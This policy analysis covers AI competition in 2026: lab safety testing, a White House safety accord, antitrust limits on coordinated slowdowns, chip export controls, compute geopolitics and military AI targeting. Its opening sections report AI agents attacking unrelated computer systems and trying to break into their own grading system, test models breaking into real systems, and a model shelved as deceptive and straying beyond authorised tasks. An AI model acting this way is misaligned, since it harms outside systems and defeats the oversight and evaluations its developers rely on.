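In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

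Months earlier, OpenAI had ignored employees' worries about the security of its models, according to a New York Times report summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Company emails showed that executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

This links a serious incident to hurry, but less firmly to competition. Executives may want tests finished quickly because a rival is about to release a model, or because they have promised customers or investors a release date. The incident also shows that rushing can be dangerous before a model is released, since agents can do damage during testing.

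Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and left them connected to the internet. A team could make that mistake whether or not it was in a hurry.

### Models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks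 after the planned release of GPT-6.1. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Leads are typically short, so even a delay of a few weeks can matter. If OpenAI's rivals release a new model every two or three months, losing a month could easily put it behind. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, because a deceptive model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. The decision shows that test results can stop a release when they reveal a fault that customers would notice. A model that was pleasant to use but made it easier to build a biological weapon would be a better test of the company's restraint.

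Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos comes closer to that. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and later to another 150 organisations. Anthropic could have sold it far more widely. But restricting its release also kept the model away from competitors who might have copied it, and sales to banks and technology companies still brought in money.

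Governments caused some of the other delays. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Washington restricted or delayed frontier models twice within five weeks because it feared cyberattacks, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These cases are good evidence that a government can slow a release, but not that the companies would have done so themselves.

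### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it too. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats.
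2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The text describes them as "committed to doing this" and adds that it might be sensible to turn the four steps into law later. Gan points out that the text contains no penalties, doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, and doesn't require them to publish the audit results.

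Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

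Independent audits could still help. The emails about OpenAI's testing suggest that employees had raised concerns and executives had not acted on them. A board committee with its own auditor might have heard those concerns sooner. But if the auditor decides that a model needs another three months of work, the company can disagree, and waiting would give its competitors time to advance.

### What may competitors agree on?

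A company can slow down by itself without breaking competition law, but several companies that agree to slow down take a much greater legal risk. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, cut output or divide up customers. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

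| What AI developers might do | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Test each other's models or report accidents to each other | Low, if they don't share prices or product plans |
| Write a common safety standard | Moderate, depending on whether it shuts out competitors |
| Agree to delay releases or limit training | High, because it looks like an agreement to cut output |
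| Obey a law that requires a pause | Low |

Lawfare applies this reasoning to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model failed would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. The scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. The legal risk rises if the companies promise each other in advance to pause, although that version is also the most likely to work. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which the law requires the pause, which would largely remove the legal risk.

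A court may strike down an agreement between competitors even if they say it protects the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that forbade members to bid against each other on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

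A limit on AI research differs somewhat from a cut in output. Gan notes that if developers devoted less of their compute to research, they could use more of it to serve customers. Customers would then get more of today's models and wait longer for better ones. But competition law also protects rivalry over new products, so a court might not accept this argument.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that uncertainty about the rules can itself discourage cooperation. In 2024, the American authorities withdrew their guidelines on how companies could work with competitors, and Anthropic asked for guidance specific to AI safety. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about safety.

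The government could also approve an agreement in advance. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. So although competition law is a good reason for companies not to arrange a slowdown in private, it is a weaker excuse for not asking the government to arrange one.

### Do company leaders want to slow down?

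In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement that soon had over 1,200 signatories. Reuters reported that they wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, and that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest".

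Amodei wrote in September that developers had to slow down. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but he left speed limits to agreements between companies and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed putting speed limits into law and said that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Anthropic had nevertheless released Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-September.

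These statements fit the theory that each company would accept a slowdown if the others had to slow down too. But they commit a company to little. A leader who says that only a binding rule will work can keep racing until there is one, and may even benefit from the rule. The Next Web cites critics who warn that big developers could handle a heavy certification process far more easily than start-ups could.

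Amodei also argues that competition can make companies more careful. When researchers choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The effect is plausible because companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei has a stake in this account, and he still describes the race to the bottom as "very real".

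Outside experts are worried too. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities as the highest of the 24. On average, they put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 12.0 to 21.6). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

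The experts thought the chance would fall to between 5 and 10 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. They apparently consider competition one of the more manageable dangers. But they were forecasting harm rather than measuring testing times, and the question covered races between states as well as companies.

### Is competition to blame?

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have tested o3 without rivals, so the best alternative is to compare companies under more and less competitive pressure. In the race models, a developer with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, and Anthropic did hold back Mythos when it was probably ahead. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it had no such lead, and two cases are too few to establish whether a lead makes developers more cautious.

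Judging by the timing, a frightening accident and the threat of liability seem to have made caution more attractive in 2026, at least for a few months. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, and companies kept releasing new models through the spring. Competition had not eased when OpenAI shelved its model and signed the accord. It did so only after the Hugging Face incident, when journalists were reading its emails and a group of lawyers was suing it.

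The public record is also a biased sample. Employees who think a model had enough testing rarely contact reporters, so press reports about testing probably overrepresent the bad cases. Companies announce when they hold a model back, but not when they release one despite doubts. Regularly published figures on how long each model was tested and how often testers asked for more time would correct both biases. Developers already have these figures, but the accord does not require them to publish any.

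## How do states compete for AI capability?

Governments compete for AI capability mostly through companies. They help domestic developers get chips, electricity and building sites, and a few can also keep foreign developers from getting them. The United States has gone furthest in holding back a rival. Its chip controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, but Chinese developers still release models that are about half a year behind the best commercially available ones.

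### How export controls work

Under an export control, a seller needs a government licence before it can ship a product abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which products and destination countries require a licence. It also claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so it can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan as well as what Nvidia sells.

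Export controls on chips take effect quickly, but buyers can try to get around them by buying smuggled chips, renting chips in another country or turning to a domestic maker. Controls on chip-making machines work more slowly, because factories keep the machines they already have, but eventually limit how many good chips the domestic maker can produce. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

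### Four years of changing rules

The United States introduced its controls on advanced chips and chip-making machines on 7 October 2022. The first version covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China powerful chips with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

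In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended chip export licensing to most of the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Exporters had until May to comply with most of the new rules, but the Trump administration dropped them that month. It had also begun requiring a licence for the H20 chip in April, then lifted that restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports, and according to Epoch AI, official sales did not resume. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

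The largest concession came in January 2026. The default had been to refuse a licence for a chip as good as the H200, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application on its merits. The main conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, are that the seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote use. The government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

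For months, Nvidia had licences and orders to sell AI chips to China but shipped nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, so no customer could obey both governments. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them.

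On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for data centres anywhere to rent chips to Chinese companies, and for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC.

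Treasury officials and the National Security Council wrote this rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes its own. One former State Department official took that as a sign that Commerce had resisted it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former executive of a chip-rental company whom officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang had lobbied for looser controls. American policy has therefore depended a good deal on who had influence with the president, which makes it hard for companies on either side to plan.

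In early December 2026, Chinese companies can still apply to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but not better ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Ways around the controls

Smugglers usually send chips to a front company in a third country, which passes them to brokers who sell them in China, where selling them is not a crime. In the largest case, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI counts chips equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s in all public smuggling allegations up to the end of 2025, less than half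 its central estimate of the total smuggled.

China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Someone apparently misdeclared about $3 billion of servers leaving Malaysia. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of this gap, which is more than sixfold, but probably not all of it.

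Renting chips was simpler and, until November, generally legal. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could not buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad. It could, however, rent time on chips that somebody else owned. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

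### Have the controls held China back?

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) examines Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's analysts estimated the site's power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, then estimated how many chips that power could supply. They looked for blurred fans and parked cars to judge which buildings were working. According to the study, workers began to clear the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By August 2026 the site had the equivalent of 81,000.

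| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | About 1.2 million |
| China's legal purchases and Huawei's output, to end of 2025 | About 1.16 million |
| Chips smuggled into China, to end of 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| VNET's data centre at Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 81,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter | About 60,000 |

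The first figure follows from Epoch AI's finding that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The last figure assumes that every chip was an H200, cost $40,000 and counts as one H100. If those assumptions are roughly right, three months of fairly small licensed sales gave China three-quarters as much compute as Huawei had installed at Horinger in nearly three years.

Horinger slightly understates China's strength because it isn't the country's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger one, which also runs on Huawei chips and is possibly used by ByteDance. It could reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, but that would still be only a third of Colossus 2's present capacity.

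The slow progress at Horinger could have causes other than the controls. China's leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not afford to buy chips on the American scale even without the controls. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get enough good chips legally, so the controls must have made chips scarcer in China, at least for buyers who want the best ones.

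The controls on chipmaking machines have probably done more lasting damage. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has to use older equipment. A large share of the big AI processors SMIC makes are faulty, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and SMIC earns more by making small phone processors instead. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025.

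The best American AI chips were also about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls. China also cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI processors need. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from almost 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028, Epoch AI estimates. Huawei's chip production would still grow in that case, but Nvidia's would grow faster.

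Critics of the export controls say they have given Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the policy had "largely backfired", though his company had sales to lose. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes experts who expect American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. That move has already begun, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI compute in China. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, which is what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about every ten days.

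Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. If they have to use Huawei's chips, their engineers will find and fix many of the faults. This is the strongest part of the critics' case, because good software would help Huawei sell its chips abroad even if the United States later lifted the controls.

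Overall, the controls have limited China's compute much more than its models. Developers with few chips can still develop models by copying, distilling and economising, but these methods are not enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers with long-running agents. A shortage of chips should therefore hurt China more as AI use grows.

### Subsidies, public computers and cheap power

Governments also pay companies to build what they would otherwise build elsewhere or not at all. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories, including up to $6.6 billion in grants to TSMC for plants in Arizona. In 2024 China put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of its national chip fund. Subsidies have helped the United States more because American factories can buy any machine they want. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still has trouble making large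 processors despite generous state support.

Public computing centres are meant to give universities and small companies computing time they could not otherwise afford. China also uses them to move computing inland. Under its Eastern Data, Western Compute programme, it builds data centres in western provinces with plenty of land and power to serve customers on the crowded coast. According to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and about 60 AI centres in 2023. The results have been mixed. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that many of the western sites still do ordinary computing and storage. The inland sites suit training best, because distance matters less for training than for quick replies to users, but training also needs the most advanced chips.

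Cheap power can partly make up for the weakness of Chinese chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents out of each megawatt, while OpenAI's fleet gets about 920, so a Chinese data centre needs roughly twice as much electricity for the same work. Sinolytics reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to 50 per cent for large data centres that use domestic chips, and the full discount would almost exactly cancel the cost of the extra electricity.

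But electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, whereas a gigawatt of American capacity at $50 billion costs about $55,000 per H100-equivalent with chips like OpenAI's. Cheap power helps China more by letting it build quickly than by saving money. An American developer may wait years for a grid connection that a Chinese province can arrange much sooner.

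### Is China in the same race?

China's approach is to replace American chips, give models away and get AI into use throughout the economy. DeepSeek plans to fill a one-gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

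China's free models and its chips support each other. The models spread quickly, and developers can tune them to run well on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and have started to train new ones. Chinese officials can offer other countries the models and chips together. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times.

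American developers often say they are racing to build superintelligence, and analysts disagree about whether China has the same goal. Those who think it doesn't point to China's official plans, which set targets for AI in factories, hospitals and government offices rather than for superintelligence. Others cite the leaders of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said his company is working towards artificial superintelligence.

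China's behaviour is better evidence of its aims than its slogans are, but most of that behaviour fits both views. A country with too few chips would favour small, efficient models and practical uses whatever its aim. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is more informative. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and thought that whoever built it would dominate the world, would probably have bought every H200 it could. Instead, Beijing discouraged purchases to protect its own chip industry, which will take many years to catch up. It may have counted on smuggled and rented chips to fill the gap. Even so, the choice suggests that in early 2026 China's leaders cared more about long-term independence than about getting ahead in AI quickly.

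### The Gulf: energy and money for chips

The Gulf states have cheap energy, empty land and a lot of money to invest, but no leading chip makers. The United States can offer them chips. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to finance American data centres at least as large. Saudi Arabia has announced three projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection by a group that campaigns for European investment in AI.

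The deal is meant to benefit both sides. American companies get power and capital that are scarce at home, and the Gulf states get a place in the industry and some protection against a future cut-off. Washington also hopes the deal will keep the Gulf states from buying Chinese chips.

So far the United States has released chips slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, an Emirati company, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi one. Each batch needs roughly 70 megawatts of power, a very small part of what the two countries have planned. Slow approvals let Washington check where the chips go, but they also make the Emirates' AI capability depend on a licence that an American official can refuse.

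The Gulf's location is another weakness. War with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by April 2026. That month, Epoch AI expected that a long crisis would slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would not stop the worldwide build-out.

### Can Europe triple its share?

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026). Earlier that month, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned to spend about €30 billion on seven AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres that European researchers and companies can share (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss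 AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026).

The gigafactories are far too small to reach that target. At $50 billion a gigawatt, €30 billion buys well under one gigawatt. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, with growth of about a quarter in the final year. That implies around 300 gigawatts in 2030, so a 15 per cent share would be 45 gigawatts, compared with about 2 gigawatts in Europe at the end of 2026. Building the difference would cost more than $2 trillion. Von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, and even if all of that went on data centres, it would cover only about a quarter of the cost.

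Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, still only slightly more than 5 per cent of the world total. Even that assumes companies build most of what they have announced. Reaching the 15 per cent target would require private investors, most of them probably American, to choose Europe over places with cheaper power and faster permits.

The target also does not specify who would own the machines. "Sovereign AI" usually means that a country can keep using AI without another government's permission. A Microsoft data centre in Portugal counts towards Europe's share, and Portuguese courts have jurisdiction over it, but it runs on American chips and an American company controls it. Europe would be better protected if it owned the data centre and ran a European model such as Mistral's, although it would still need replacement chips every few years.

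### What smaller countries can do

A small country cannot build every part of an AI industry, so it has to choose which kind of dependence to accept. It can pool money with its neighbours, as EU members plan to do with AI gigafactories. Pooling pays for larger machines, but the members have to agree on where to put them and who may use them first, which can easily take longer than a chip stays up to date.

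A state can also specialise in something that others need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC and South Korea makes much of the memory. These countries own little of the world's compute, but larger powers have a strong reason not to cut them off. Few countries can copy them, because companies like these take decades to build. A country that specialises may have to take sides, as the Netherlands did when the United States asked it to restrict ASML's sales to China.

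Most countries will probably align at least in part with a larger power, by hosting American data centres or adopting Chinese models and chips. This can be risky. Malaysia attracted foreign data centres partly because it stayed open to customers from both sides, then appeared on the American list in November. Brazil, where two gigawatt-scale projects have been announced, is also on the list.

Open-weight models give states some cheap protection against losing access to foreign AI. Servers with 5,000 H100s cost about $200 million, which many governments could afford. These servers could not train a leading model, but they could run a good open model for hospitals, tax offices and schools if a foreign supplier withdrew. The country would get new capabilities about half a year late, and only for as long as somebody kept publishing the weights.

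### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other, because what one does to protect itself makes the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to limit their most powerful AI projects or to build as fast as they can. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them.

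| | Rival limits its projects | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We limit ours | 4 | 0 |
| We build | 3 | 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint. But holding back while the rival builds is a disaster, so restraint depends on trust, as it does between companies. If *p* is again the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back will therefore build. The rival sees the new data centres, becomes less trusting and builds too, and both get 2 instead of 4.

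AI makes such misunderstandings likely because a data centre that designs medicines looks the same as one that plans cyberattacks. If being the only country to build were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it brought lasting dominance, both countries would build even if they trusted each other completely.

American officials present the chip controls as a defence against Chinese military and cyber power, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep their country poor and weak. China has responded by building a separate chip industry. In 2025 it also restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, in response to American tariffs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Each side now has a stronger reason to reduce its dependence on the other, and as it does so, it has less to lose from a complete break.

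### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI before joining Meta. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say the great powers are already in this position.

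Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would put everybody in danger if it lost control. The rivals would therefore spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack its computers or power supply openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would not try to build superintelligence. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and let others verify what they are doing.

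A rival gains from sabotage, on average, when

*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, *L* is what the rival would then lose, *s* is the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. If *L* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the left side is 40. A covert cyberattack that costs 10 is then worthwhile, while a missile strike that costs 60 is not.

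The main objections concern these quantities. Outsiders cannot observe *q* well. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and METR needed weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A rival that underestimates *q* will act too late, and one that overestimates it may attack a harmless project.

Sabotage may also fail, or work only briefly. A developer can keep copies of its weights, spread its training over many sites and start again after an attack. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without causing a war. The attack supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that states can get away with sabotage, but it only delayed the Iranian programme. A delay of a few months might be enough in a close race, though the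 attacker would have to keep repeating the sabotage.

The cost *C* could be enormous, since bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and leaders may not believe that anyone would do it. The threat could also lead states to bury their data centres and hide their research, so that rivals would know even less about *q*. The proposal seems more convincing as a warning about what a frightened state might do than as a plan for stability.

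### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start government talks on AI, the first under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting worse.

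*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024, on human control of nuclear weapons.

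If a swarm of American AI agents got out of control and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated systems in 2026, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick, believable warning through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. Regular contact may also raise *p* a little in the two-country example.

None of these agreements limits how much compute either country may use or how fast it may develop AI, and neither side has announced any inspections. The November chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes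 linger* (Ng, 2026).

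## What military and political power does AI capability give?

AI has helped the United States choose bombing targets much faster, but it has not brought victory in the war where the country relied on it most. AI companies have gained some power to refuse government demands, though governments have shown that they can retaliate harshly. The idea that AI could let a small group rule a country without anyone else's help is much more speculative, because it would require machines that can replace soldiers and officials.

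In the table, "observed" means something has happened, "plausible" means it has a close precedent or existing technology could do it, and "speculative" means it would take far more capable AI.

| Route to power | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets faster | War on Iran, 2026 | Observed |
| Winning a war by choosing targets faster | None from Iran, which was still fighting after nine months | Plausible |
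| Breaking into computer systems | A spying campaign in 2025 and accidents during tests | Observed |
| Crippling a major power by cyberattack | None | Speculative |
| A company refusing a government | Anthropic and Microsoft | Observed, with limited effect |
| A government cutting off an ally's AI | Ukraine's loss of satellite images in 2025 | Plausible |
| Seizing a country without its soldiers and officials | None | Speculative |
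| Ruling without needing citizens' work | Oil states, in part | Speculative |

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System is software from Palantir, an American data company, that combines military intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. A user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Staff previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this.

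In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is about a hundredfold reduction in labour, but only for targeting, and the people using Maven were not under fire.

The US war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said Maven, an AI system, identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

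CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. But in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, describes the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, so the tenfold figure is probably a better measure of how fast staff can process targets than of how many targets a large air force can hit.

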